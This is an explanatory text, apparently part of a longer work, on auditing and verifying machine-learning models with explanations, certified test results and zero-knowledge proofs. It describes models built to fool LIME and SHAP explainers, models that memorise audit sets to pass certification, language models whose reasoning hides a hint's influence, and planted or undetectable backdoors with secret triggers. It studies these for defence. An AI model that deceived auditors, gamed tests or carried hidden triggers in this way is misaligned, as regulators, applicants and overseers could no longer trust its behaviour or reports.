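Slack and colleagues tried this on records of US criminal defendants, US communities' crime rates and German loan applicants. They made the biased rule f as extreme as possible, using only race for the US data and only gender for the loans. The harmless rule used an irrelevant random feature for the US data and the loan's instalment rate for the German data. LIME ranked the harmless rule's feature as the most important one for every defendant and community in the test data, and for 91% of the loan applicants. Yet the models gave the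 same output as the biased rule in every real case. In one defendant's explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and its full weight moved to the irrelevant feature.

SHAP was harder to fool. With a single harmless feature, the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place in SHAP's ranking for 84% of defendants, 85% of loan applicants and all the communities. But the attacking models matched the biased rule in only 75% to 91% of real cases, because their detectors sometimes misclassified real records as artificial.

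A lender could commit to such a model and use ExpProof honestly. The joint random numbers would be genuine, the model would really have given every listed prediction, and the coefficients would fit those predictions as well as possible. The proof would pass because the deception is part of the committed model. Yadav and colleagues state this limit. They note that a developer can also directly reward a model for innocent explanations during training, and that preventing this would require a proof of training, which ExpProof doesn't include.

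ExpProof doesn't test the Slack attack against its own system, where the attack might be harder to carry out. The system publishes the model's architecture, so a separate detector would be visible, and a small network would have to learn to recognise artificial applicants through its ordinary weights. ExpProof's noise also has a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 1 in the original attack, so the artificial applicants stay closer to the real one. However, ExpProof's security proof doesn't rule out this kind of cheating.

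Publishing the settings in advance doesn't help much against this attack. Slack and colleagues varied LIME's bandwidth over a wide range, and their models fooled it equally well each time. The lender also learns from the published settings which method its model has to fool. Models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, so a regulator could wait until the lender has committed to a model before choosing the explanation method. A lender that expects this could try to build a model that fools both.

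### Attempts to catch the deception

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compare the model's answers on artificial cases with its answers on real ones nearby. An auditor first collects realistic cases and records what the model decides for each. For every case that LIME or SHAP invents, the auditor then finds the 15 nearest real ones and computes

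score = d_other / (d_other + d_same),

where d_same is the distance to the neighbours that got the same decision and d_other the distance to those that got a different one. If the model approves an invented applicant but refused all 15 real neighbours, the score is zero. One low score proves little, but many of them suggest that the model treats artificial cases differently. The auditor can also discard the low-scoring cases and invent new ones until enough plausible ones remain for an explanation.

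Filtering worked well on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues had used, usually bringing race or gender back towards the top of the explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer also report that they could detect every attack without flagging an honest model, but for LIME the alarm threshold had to be between 0.11, the highest result for an honest model, and 0.12, the lowest for a dishonest one. When they repeated the experiment ten times, each of these results had a standard deviation of about 0.01, as large as the gap between them. With SHAP the gap was much wider, and any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked.

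The auditor needs a supply of realistic cases, which can be expensive to collect, and must send the explainer's queries slowly enough to avoid suspicion. Carmichael and Scheirer also do not cover models that deceive the explainer only occasionally, which would be harder to detect.

SHLIME, the method of Chauhan and colleagues, multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. LIME resists a poor detector but fails abruptly against a good one, while SHAP starts to fail against poorer detectors, but more gradually. In tests on the criminal records, the product resisted better detectors than either method alone. But Chauhan and colleagues tested it only with detectors built for LIME or SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would need an attack aimed at the combination. Multiplication is also a weakness, because an attack that reduces the LIME value for race to zero, as in the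 defendant's example, makes the product zero whatever the SHAP value.

Bordt and colleagues have a more basic objection to auditing through explanations, which is that an auditor who can query the model with realistic cases doesn't need LIME. She can change the neighbourhood in a set of applications and see how the decisions change, or compare refusal rates between groups. Carmichael and Scheirer's defence relies on the same kind of access and data. The defence can still be useful, because an auditor may not know which features to suspect, but direct tests would usually give her firmer evidence.

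A single applicant could ask for something similar. The lender has already proved that the committed model refuses the application. The applicant could name another neighbourhood and ask for a proof of what the same model decides when only that detail is changed. If the model approves the altered application, the applicant knows that the neighbourhood made the difference, without relying on a bandwidth or a reference group. The applicant chooses which change to test, and the altered application can be realistic enough to make a detector much less reliable.

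Questioning the model has limits too. The lender would have to cap the number of questions, because enough answers would let a competitor reconstruct the model. A feature such as the applicant's bank branch could stand in for the neighbourhood, so changing the neighbourhood alone might have no effect. The applicant would also need to know which details the model takes as input.

### A language model's written reasons

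A lender could instead ask a language model to read the application and write its reasons before the decision. A proof of inference can show that the committed model wrote exactly those reasons, so the lender can't replace them with a more convenient account.

The proof doesn't show that the reasons led to the decision. The model computes its decision from both the application and the reasons it has written, so it could have written three paragraphs about credit history and then refused the loan because of the applicant's neighbourhood.

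Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer but its reasoning doesn't mention using the hint, the reasoning is unfaithful, because it leaves out something that changed the answer. A 2025 Anthropic study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the suggested answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

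*Lie to Me: How Faithful Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Open-Weight Reasoning Models?* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and information the model shouldn't have had. In 41,832 runs, hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a developer had trained a model predicted this share better than the model's size did.

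These percentages depend on what the researcher counts as an admission. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on a user's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed with each other hardly more often than they would by chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the choice of classifier can't easily explain a range from about 40% to 90%.

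Young also searched the models' private reasoning and their answers to users for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the private texts and 28.6% of the answers. He takes this as a sign that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. Part of the gap could arise because a short answer leaves out much of the reasoning, and because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. A client who sees only the answer misses most of these mentions. The host could commit to the private text and open it to an auditor later.

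The model may also write its private reasoning after it has already reached an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' internal activations, which found that some models settle on an answer early but keep writing out their reasoning. A proof would confirm that the model wrote this reasoning even if the reasoning didn't determine the answer.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. Young cites researchers who argue that it often contains signs of unsafe behaviour even when it doesn't match the model's calculation. A signal that is right most of the time can help a monitor that reads thousands of transcripts, but it is less useful to the refused applicant, who has only one set of reasons. Even the model that mentioned the hint most often in Young's experiment left it out in about one in ten of the cases where the hint had changed the answer.

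Here too, the applicant can learn more if the lender runs the committed language model on the same application with only the neighbourhood changed and proves both decisions. One pair of runs could differ by chance, so the lender would have to run both versions several times with jointly chosen random numbers. If the model refused the original in 18 of 20 runs and the altered application in 3 of 20, the applicant would have good evidence that the neighbourhood affected the decision, even if the model's written reasons were about credit history.

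## Does a certified test result hold once the model is in use?

An applicant can learn how the lender's model treats one person by asking for a second decision with one detail changed. But a regulator wants to know how often the model is wrong across thousands of people, or how much more often it refuses one group than another. An auditor can measure this on a set of test cases and certify the result. The lender can then prove to each applicant that the certified model made the decision.

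### Certifying a committed model

The scheme has two stages. In the first, the lender commits to its model. The auditor supplies a set of test cases, called the audit set, and the lender proves how many of them the committed model gets right. If the result is good enough, the auditor signs the commitment. In the second stage, the lender sends each applicant a decision with a proof that the model in the signed commitment produced it. The model's weights stay secret throughout.

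This stops a lender from showing the auditor one model and using another on applicants. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, call such a switch a Volkswagen scenario, after the carmaker whose software made diesel engines run more cleanly during emissions tests. In their example, a vendor trains a model to be safe and unbiased, reports the test results, and then serves a version without that training because it performs better. Under the two-stage scheme, the second version would not match the signed commitment, so the vendor could not produce a valid proof for any of its answers.

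South and colleagues built both stages with ezkl, the proof software that Trail of Bits later reviewed. For each test case, the developer produces a proof that contains the model's output and a hash of its weights. Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that the hash is always the same, and count the correct answers. Because the proofs include every output, readers can also look for problems that the developer didn't report, such as a face recognition system with good overall accuracy working much better on white and male faces. A competitor could also use the outputs to train a copy of the model. To prevent that, the developer can use more computing to add a further proof that reveals only the accuracy figure.

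The table gives South and colleagues' proving times for some of their models, and how long it would take to prove 10,000 test cases one after another.

| Model | Weights | One proof | 10,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 17 min |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 8 h |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 9 h |
| Small language model, one token | 250,000 | 46 min | 322 days |

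A lender with a simple credit model could therefore prove its results on a large audit set overnight. The last row is out of date because zkGPT is much faster, even on a far larger language model. A developer can also run many proofs in parallel.

In the second stage, South and colleagues let clients challenge individual answers when proving every answer would cost too much. A client who pays for a proof needs some chance of recovering the money. If a proof costs $1 and one answer in 50 is false, a $50 reward for each failed proof would cover the cost of random challenges on average.

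### A fairness certificate for one applicant

An accuracy figure is an average, and a refused applicant may care more about their own case. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, designed a certificate that accompanies each decision and concerns the person who receives it. They call a model f fair at the applicant's data x\* up to a distance ε if

f(x) = f(x\*) for every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε,

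where the distance ignores sensitive features such as sex or nationality. Everyone whose other details are close enough to the applicant's must get the same decision, whatever their sensitive features. The certificate states ε, and a larger value is better.

Suppose a lender approves an application if 3 × income + 4 × credit history reaches a threshold, with both features on a standard scale. The threshold is 5 in one neighbourhood and 7.5 in another, and neighbourhood is the sensitive feature. An applicant with an income of 2 and a credit history of 1 scores 10. Their distance from the point where the decision changes is (10 − 5)/√(3² + 4²) = 1 in the first neighbourhood and (10 − 7.5)/5 = 0.5 in the second. The certificate gives the smaller distance, 0.5.

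If the second threshold were 12, the same applicant would get a loan in one neighbourhood and be refused in the other, so no value of ε would satisfy the definition. The main steps of FairProof measure the distance separately for each value of the sensitive feature and take the smallest. They don't list a check that the decisions match, and without that check they seem to give 0.4 here. A lender's proof would need it.

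A neural network has no single formula like this one, but FairProof covers networks that use the ReLU activation function, and these behave like a weighted sum within each of many small regions of possible inputs. The lender starts in the applicant's region and searches outward through neighbouring regions, nearest first, until it reaches a point where the decision changes. It then proves that it searched in the right order and measured the distances correctly. To save work, it measures the distance to the whole flat surface on which a piece of the boundary lies. This is never more than the distance to the piece itself, so the shortcut can understate the model's fairness but not overstate it.

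For a dataset of German loan applications, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 KB in size. The networks were tiny, with at most ten hidden neurons. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be feasible for very large models. The certificate also treats every feature outside the sensitive list as legitimate, even a bank branch that reveals the applicant's neighbourhood.

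FairProof has no audit set, so a developer cannot prepare for one. But it gives a regulator no assurance before the lender starts making decisions. That assurance requires the auditor to test the model in advance.

### Passing an audit by memorising it

The first-stage proof shows only that the committed model correctly decides, say, 95% of the cases in one audit set, but the auditor wants to know how well the model will do on future applicants.

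A lender that knows the audit set before it commits to a model can design the model to pass the audit but treat real applicants differently. For example, the model could store the right answers to 1,000 audit cases and refuse everybody else. It would score 100% in the audit, and the auditor would sign the commitment. The lender could then refuse nearly every applicant and attach a valid proof to each refusal, because it would still be using the audited model. An auditor who could inspect the model would probably notice the stored answers, but the zero-knowledge proof hides the weights that contain them.

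*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can do this without an explicit list of answers. Many models can memorise individual training examples. A decision tree, for instance, sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and with enough questions it can separate a single audit case from everything around it. A developer that knows the audit set can choose training data that teach the model the right answers for those cases and a different rule for all others. Luck and colleagues call this data forging. Because the developer runs the standard training procedure unaltered, even a proof of training would pass.

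Developers often know the audit set. Many proposed schemes use public datasets, and when one company audits another's model, the auditor usually discloses its test data without first making sure the model is final. South and colleagues warned in 2024 that a developer could overfit its model to the test and then faithfully serve that model.

Luck and colleagues tried the attack on six public datasets commonly used to study fairness. These cover loan applications, credit card defaults, income, employment, US criminal defendants and crime rates in US communities. They set aside 30% of each dataset as fresh cases and used 1,000 other cases as the audit set (500 for the smallest dataset). Their main experiments used decision trees, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

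In one attack, the model's accuracy was over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh cases. That is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, because the developer had deliberately trained the model to give wrong answers. A real lender would have little use for such a model and would gain more from another version of the attack. Luck and colleagues describe this version with an insurance company that saves money by rejecting claims, and they simulated it with the employment data. The rejection rate stayed close to that of an honest model on the audit set but approached 100% on fresh cases. Accuracy on the fresh cases fell only to about 60%, because about 60% of them should have been rejected anyway.

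The measure of fairness was demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives a favourable answer to two groups. If a model approves 70% of men and 60% of women, the gap is 0.1. A gap of 1 means that everyone in one group gets a favourable answer and nobody in the other does. On three of the datasets, with sex as the sensitive feature, the attack produced a gap close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1 on fresh cases.

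Luck and colleagues also report that knowing part of the audit set can be enough. For an accuracy test with a high pass mark, however, the developer would need to know most of it. If the pass mark is 95% and the developer knows half the cases, a model that gets all of those right must still get about 90% of the other half right, so its accuracy on fresh cases can't be much lower than 90%. If the developer knows 90% of the cases, the model needs only 50% accuracy on the rest.

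Other kinds of model were harder to manipulate. A modified attack worked on three datasets against XGBoost, a popular method that combines hundreds of trees. There is less evidence for neural networks. On the employment data, they averaged 88.82% on the audit set and 69.83% on fresh cases, a serious gap but a much smaller one than for decision trees. Luck and colleagues did not test language models.

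### Statistical tests of the training data

An auditor could try to detect forged training data by comparing them with the audit set. The developer would commit to its training data and prove the result of a statistical test on them without revealing them. Luck and colleagues tried two standard tests on each feature separately. Welch's t-test checks whether two samples could come from populations with the same average, and Levene's test checks whether those populations could have the same spread.

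Neither test detected the attack. The forged data resembled the audit set more closely than honest data did, because the developer had added many extra copies of the audit cases to its training data. For the ages of people in one category, the t-test statistic, which is zero when the averages are identical, was 0.65 for honest data and 0.003 for forged data. Luck and colleagues also proved that adding copies in this way defeats any test from a broad family, which includes comparisons of averages.

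The proof doesn't rule out every possible check. An auditor could require proof that no audit case appears in the training data, which would catch the simplest version of the attack. But the developer could probably evade this check by altering each copied case slightly, and the auditor would then have to decide how similar two records can be and still count as different people's.

### Which published schemes are vulnerable?

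Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six prove accuracy on an audit set, and their designers either suggest using public data or don't specify when the developer first sees the cases. One of these three is zkCNN, the early system for image classifiers. All three can resist the attack if the developer has to commit to a model before seeing the data.

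The other three vulnerable schemes let the developer choose the data. In one, the developer proves that a decision tree is fair on its own training records. In another, the developer generates artificial cases from those records and sends them to the auditor. The third certifies differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's record has much influence on a trained model. Training methods achieve this by adding random noise, and the amount is calculated assuming that each person appears once. If the developer enters someone's record many times, that person gets much weaker protection than the certificate states.

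Three schemes resisted data forging. FairProof has no audit set to memorise. Kang and colleagues had already put the steps in a safe order in their 2022 accuracy test for image classifiers, where the developer commits to the model and the client commits to the test set before the client reveals it. Both sides also put down deposits, and a developer that can't prove the promised accuracy loses its deposit.

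The third is OATH, described in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024). Its first stage uses a fixed set of cases, which a developer could exploit if the developer chose the cases. But OATH then checks fairness on the questions that clients send. Franzese-McLaughlin helped design OATH, and Nicolas Papernot, who also co-wrote the study, helped design two of the schemes it found vulnerable.

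None of the nine has faulty cryptography, according to Luck and colleagues. Each proof establishes exactly its stated claim, but an auditor may assume it proves more.

*FairZK* (2025), which was not among the nine, avoids individual test cases in a different way. It calculates a bound on a model's unfairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs. The method uses no test dataset that the developer could memorise, but the summary information has to be accurate. FairZK proved such a bound for a model with 47 million weights in 343 seconds.

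### Commit, then sample, then prove

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose is to fix the order of the steps:

1. The developer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws n cases at random from the population on which the model will be used, and reveals them.
3. The developer proves the committed model's error rate on those cases.

A developer can still build a model that memorises test cases, but not ones that nobody has drawn yet. The measured error rate is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true one, and the auditor can calculate how far off it is likely to be.

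Let Xᵢ be 1 if the model gets case i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The true error rate ℓ is the probability of a wrong answer on a random case, and the measured error rate is m = ΣXᵢ/n. The auditor wants to know how likely m is to exceed ℓ by some margin δ or more. For any positive number λ, this happens exactly when e^(λΣ(Xᵢ − ℓ)) is at least e^(λnδ). A positive quantity with average A reaches a level B with probability at most A/B, so

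Pr(m − ℓ ≥ δ) ≤ e^(−λnδ) · E[e^(λΣ(Xᵢ − ℓ))],

where E stands for an average over all the samples that the auditor might draw. The model was fixed before the auditor drew the cases, and each draw is independent of the others. The average on the right is therefore a product of n separate averages, one for each case. A standard result puts each of them at no more than e^(λ²/8), because Xᵢ can vary only between 0 and 1. The whole bound becomes

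e^(−λnδ + nλ²/8),

which is smallest when λ = 4δ. It then equals e^(−2nδ²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so

Pr(|m − ℓ| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²).

This is Hoeffding's inequality. It would not hold if the developer had seen the cases first, because the choice of model would then depend on the sample and the average would no longer split into separate factors.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is 2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = 8, and 2e⁻⁸ is about 0.0007. If an audit uses 10,000 random cases, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by two percentage points or more is therefore at most about 0.07%.

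Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%. To avoid failing good models by bad luck, it passes any model with a measured error rate of up to 7%, a margin δ of 2 percentage points. The probability of failing a model whose true error rate is 5% or less is then at most 0.0007, as is the probability of passing one whose true error rate is above 9%. Models between 5% and 9% may pass or fail. In general, if the auditor's target is t, the certificate supports the claim that the true error rate is at most t + 2δ.

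Halving the margin δ takes four times as many cases, so the auditor would need 40,000 to narrow the range to between 5% and 7%. But Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of cases needed when errors are rare, because it has to hold for any error rate. A tighter calculation for the example shows that about 3,000 cases are enough to distinguish 5% from 9% with the same confidence. Using fewer cases reduces the developer's work, since the developer has to prove the model's answer on each one.

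Fairness takes more data. To estimate a gap between two groups, the auditor has to measure an approval rate in each, and both can be off by δ. Luck and colleagues therefore let a model pass with a measured gap of up to t + 2δ, and the certificate then supports a claim of t + 4δ. The probability of a mistake is at most

4e^(−2kδ²),

where k is the number of cases in the smaller group. If that group provides only 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, the formula gives 1.8 for δ = 0.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here. Bringing it down to 0.001 takes about 10,400 cases from the smaller group. The auditor can save effort by sampling the two groups separately.

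### When the certificate applies

These probabilities describe a single audit. If a lender could submit one bad model after another, its chance of getting one through would rise to as much as 7% after 100 attempts. The auditor therefore has to limit the number of attempts and record the failures. It also has to draw new cases for each audit, because a lender that has seen the old ones can train its next model on them.

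The scheme's main practical drawback is the cost of fresh data. Luck and colleagues suggest that auditors could instead keep their cases secret even during the audit by using secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. Auditors could then reuse the same cases, but the proof would require more computation.

The auditor's labels, which the test treats as the correct answers, also have to be accurate. If 3% of them are wrong, the true error rate could be three percentage points higher than the measured one, and testing more cases would not correct this. Good labels are particularly hard to get for a credit model, because an auditor can find out whether past borrowers repaid their loans but not whether refused applicants would have. A demographic parity audit avoids this problem because it needs only the model's decisions and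 each person's group.

The certificate applies only to the population that the auditor sampled. If the auditor draws cases from the whole country and the lender works mainly in poor districts, the error rate among its customers could be much higher than 9%. The error rate could also rise if the economy changes after the audit. Even if the auditor samples the right population, an average can hide bad results for small groups. A model could be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants while adding only one percentage point to its overall error rate. An average is even less likely to reveal behaviour that appears only on inputs with a rare trigger.

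The auditor must also certify everything that determines the decision. For example, a lender compares a credit model's score with a cutoff. If the commitment covers only the model, the lender can pass the audit with one cutoff and then apply a stricter one in certain neighbourhoods, and every proof of a score will still be valid. The commitment, the audit and each applicant's proof must therefore all include the cutoff.

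Checking decisions after deployment, as OATH does, removes the uncertainty about the population. The auditor receives commitments to the clients' questions and the model's answers, and the lender later proves that the answers came from the certified model and were fair across groups. This works only if the lender, its clients and the auditor don't collude, since a lender could otherwise have friendly clients send questions that improve its figures. The check also reveals unfair treatment only after some applicants have suffered it, so a regulator would still want an audit beforehand.

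## Can a developer commit to a model that was built to mislead?

A proof of inference establishes that y = f(W, x) for the committed weights W. The equation holds even if the developer hid something in W. Suppose the lender buys its credit model from an outside developer, which has built it to approve anyone whose requested loan amount ends in certain digits. The developer sells the digits to people whom the model would otherwise refuse. The lender suspects nothing, runs the model faithfully, and can produce a valid proof for each of these approvals.

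A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only on inputs containing a trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to pick out suspicious returns. The developer could build in a secret list of people whom the model never flags. It could also charge tax evaders for a tiny change to their address, such as writing "E" instead of "East", that gets a fraudulent return past the model.

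### Backdoors, bias and honest mistakes

A developer can also slant a model's ordinary answers. If the company behind a chatbot also makes phones, it could train the model to favour them when users ask which phone to buy. An auditor can test for this by describing the same phone under two brand names, putting each version to the model in 1,000 randomly drawn questions, and counting the recommendations. Each measured rate has at most a 1.3% chance of being off by five percentage points or more, by Hoeffding's inequality. If the model recommends the phone 60% of the time under the developer's name and 40% under a rival's, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

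A poor model built in good faith can fail the same kind of test. A credit model trained on old records might underrate applicants in new occupations, though nobody wanted it to. The weights don't record what the developer intended, so neither a proof nor a test can show whether a bias was deliberate. An auditor can still measure the harm and refuse to certify the model.

With a backdoor, the auditor first has to hit the trigger. If one input in a million carries it, the probability that 10,000 random test cases include at least one is

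1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

If the pattern that triggers a wrong answer appears in one in a million cases, the auditor would need to test about three million cases for a 95% chance of seeing it. If it did appear in a test of 10,000 cases, the one wrong answer would change the measured error rate by only 0.01 percentage points, and the auditor would probably put it down to an ordinary mistake. The pattern could also be rarer than one in a million, because the developer can choose one that no honest applicant ever produces, so that it appears only when a customer of the developer uses it.

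Some cases lie in between. A chatbot that gives slanted answers only to questions about one small town is heavily biased from its residents' point of view, but a national audit would hardly ever include questions about the town.

### What makes a backdoor undetectable?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an auditor cannot find the trigger for some backdoors, even with methods cleverer than random testing.

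They consider classifiers that answer yes or no. Let h be a classifier from honest training and h̃ one with a backdoor. The developer of h̃ also holds a secret key. With the key, it can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test A that runs in a feasible time,

|Pr(A(h̃) = 1) − Pr(A(h) = 1)| is negligible,

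where A outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The strength of the claim depends on what A can see. A black-box test can only send inputs and read the answers. A white-box test can also read the architecture and all the weights.

The black-box result covers every classifier, however it was trained. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers. Reading the weights doesn't change this, although it might reveal that the classifier contains an odd extra mechanism. Someone who sees triggered inputs can't use them to produce new ones, so the developer's customers couldn't start selling their own.

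The black-box result alone is a problem for a secret credit model, because the zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the auditor, who can then only query the model.

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to two kinds of small network, both with a single hidden layer whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. For networks that use cosines in that layer, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as does much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. For networks that use ReLU, it assumes that certain hidden patterns in random data are hard to find. Under these assumptions, no feasible test can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to all its weights, its training data and the random numbers used to create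 it. However, anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can work out the backdoor's key.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box result as a proof of concept. It doesn't cover deep networks, which adjust all their weights after random initialization, or language models. They leave open whether a backdoor could survive that training.

A client may not be able to remove a backdoor by continuing the training on its own data. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that any neural network can be rebuilt as one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives identical answers and on which further training by the usual method has no effect. A client who tried it would at least notice that the weights had not changed.

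### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences try to neutralise a backdoor without checking whether the model has one. The 2022 work on undetectable backdoors includes a defence in which the client adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. If the trigger is a small change to the input, the noise masks it. But the client has to know roughly how small the change is, and a developer that knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger. A developer that wants to harm a particular person can also corrupt the answers for every input close to that person's, so that all the noisy copies get the wrong answer too.

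The 2024 method by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoids the neighbourhood of the suspicious input. It runs the model on other inputs and calculates the answer from the results, using an idea from the 1980s for correcting programs that are wrong on a few inputs.

Suppose the correct credit score is 3 × income + 4 × credit history, with both on a standard scale, and an applicant has an income of 2 and a credit history of 1. The lender doesn't trust the model's answer for this applicant. It draws two random people, A with (1.2, −0.4) and B with (0.5, 1.1), and works out a third, C, by adding A and B and subtracting the applicant, which gives (−0.3, −0.3). The model scores them at 2.0, 5.9 and −2.1. Since the correct score is a weighted sum, the applicant's score must be

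2.0 + 5.9 − (−2.1) = 10.

This is the score the formula gives when applied directly to the applicant. A trigger bought from the developer would have had no effect, because the model never saw the application. If at most 1% of ordinary inputs get corrupted answers, all three scores are right at least 97% of the time, and the lender can repeat the calculation with other people and take the median. The real method draws the people more carefully than this example does, so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random member of the population.

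A lender could commit to this whole procedure along with the model, using random numbers it picks jointly with the applicant. Eleven repetitions would take 33 predictions, far fewer than the 301 in a proof of a LIME explanation.

The method depends on what the correct answers look like. Goldwasser and colleagues can handle cases where those answers are close to a weighted sum, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, and they show that no method of this kind can work for every population. The assumption about the correct answers doesn't depend on the model, so a dishonest developer can't make it false, though someone has to know that it's true. It might be roughly true of loan repayments, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a chatbot's answer about a refund.

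The example has another limit. If the model marked down a whole district by five points, the random people's scores would have the same bias, and so would the result.

### What is known about language models

Attackers usually plant backdoors in language models by poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair triggered inputs with the response they want. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such a backdoor can't be much harder to reconstruct than it was to plant.

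Suppose an attacker used 5,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs count as triggers. A defender with 5,000 labelled examples of its own can run the same training procedure on them. If the attacker's training worked, the defender's will normally work too, producing a second model that reacts to the same triggers with about the same error rate. The defender can use this model to detect triggers. If a rule were too complicated for the defender to learn this way, it would also have been too complicated for the attacker to teach.

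Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. In one experiment, the trigger depended on a secret position in the input, and the attack and the reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. In another, the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, and neither did better than chance. Published backdoors that respond to sentence structure or writing style followed the same pattern.

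The result is reassuring about an outsider who can slip examples into a developer's training data, but much less so about a dishonest developer. A developer can write a backdoor directly into the weights (as Draguns and colleagues did with a language model in 2024), choose the random numbers used in training, or craft special training inputs. Kaneko explicitly excludes these methods.

The defender also needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a known backdoor from discovering that one exists. The examples might come from people deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, or from an investigation after something has gone wrong. If the lender caught a few customers of the dishonest developer, it might be able to learn the rule and search its past approvals for others. An auditor who is examining a new language model and has no reason to suspect it has no such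 examples.

### Proving how the model was trained

If nobody can find a backdoor in the finished weights, the auditor can ask how the developer produced them. A proof of training makes this claim: for a public training program Train and public commitments to the data D and the weights W, the developer knows D and W that open the commitments and satisfy

W = Train(D, s).

The seed s fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the data and the weights stay secret.

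Training consists of many small steps. Take a model with a single weight w = 2 that predicts wx, and a training record with x = 3 and a correct answer of 5. The prediction is 6, so the error is 1. The usual method, gradient descent, changes the weight in proportion to the error times the input. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is

w′ = 2 − 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 1.7,

and the prediction becomes 5.1. To prove this step, the developer shows that the old weight opens the previous commitment, that the record is the one the seed selects from the committed data, that the error and the new weight satisfy these equations, and that the new weight opens the next commitment. The next step has to start from there. A developer that edited the weights by hand between two steps would break the chain.

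In a neural network, each layer computes Z = WX on the way forward. Training then works backwards from the error. Let G be the matrix of how the error would change with each entry of Z. The layer needs two more matrix products, GXᵀ to find the change in its weights and WᵀG to pass the error back to the previous layer. Sum-check can prove all three products, and lookups handle the activation functions as they do in inference. Proving one training step therefore takes roughly three times the matrix work of proving one prediction on the same data, and a training run has thousands of steps or more.

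Researchers first tried to verify training without proving every step. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", in which the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and a verifier re-runs some of the intervals to check that the results are close to the saved weights. The verifier has to tolerate small differences between machines. A year later, Rui Zhang and colleagues forged records that stayed within the tolerance and took less work to produce than real training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, class the method as requiring little computation but giving only statistical assurance.

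Another early system, VeriML, gave cryptographic proofs for a random sample of training steps, according to *VeriLoRA* (2025). These proofs would probably miss a developer that cheats only in the step that inserts a backdoor, just as proofs of randomly chosen answers would probably miss one that cheats on a single answer.

Sanjam Garg and colleagues first formally defined a zero-knowledge proof of training in 2023 and built one for logistic regression, a simple formula that many lenders use. In their test on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, the developer needed about an hour to process the data and under ten minutes for the part of the proof that depended on the model. A proof of the entire training run is therefore practical for a lender with a model of this kind.

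Proofs of training take more computation for neural networks. *zkDL* (2023) proved one training step of an eight-layer network with ten million weights in less than a second. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which needed 15 minutes per step for an image classifier of the same size. The classifier uses most of its weights many times for each image, and Kaizen also merges the proofs of all the steps into one, so the client's work doesn't grow with the length of training.

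For language models, the available systems prove only fine-tuning done with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. *VeriLoRA* and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) both work this way.

| System | What it trained | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression with 1,024 features | Just over an hour for the whole run | About half a minute |
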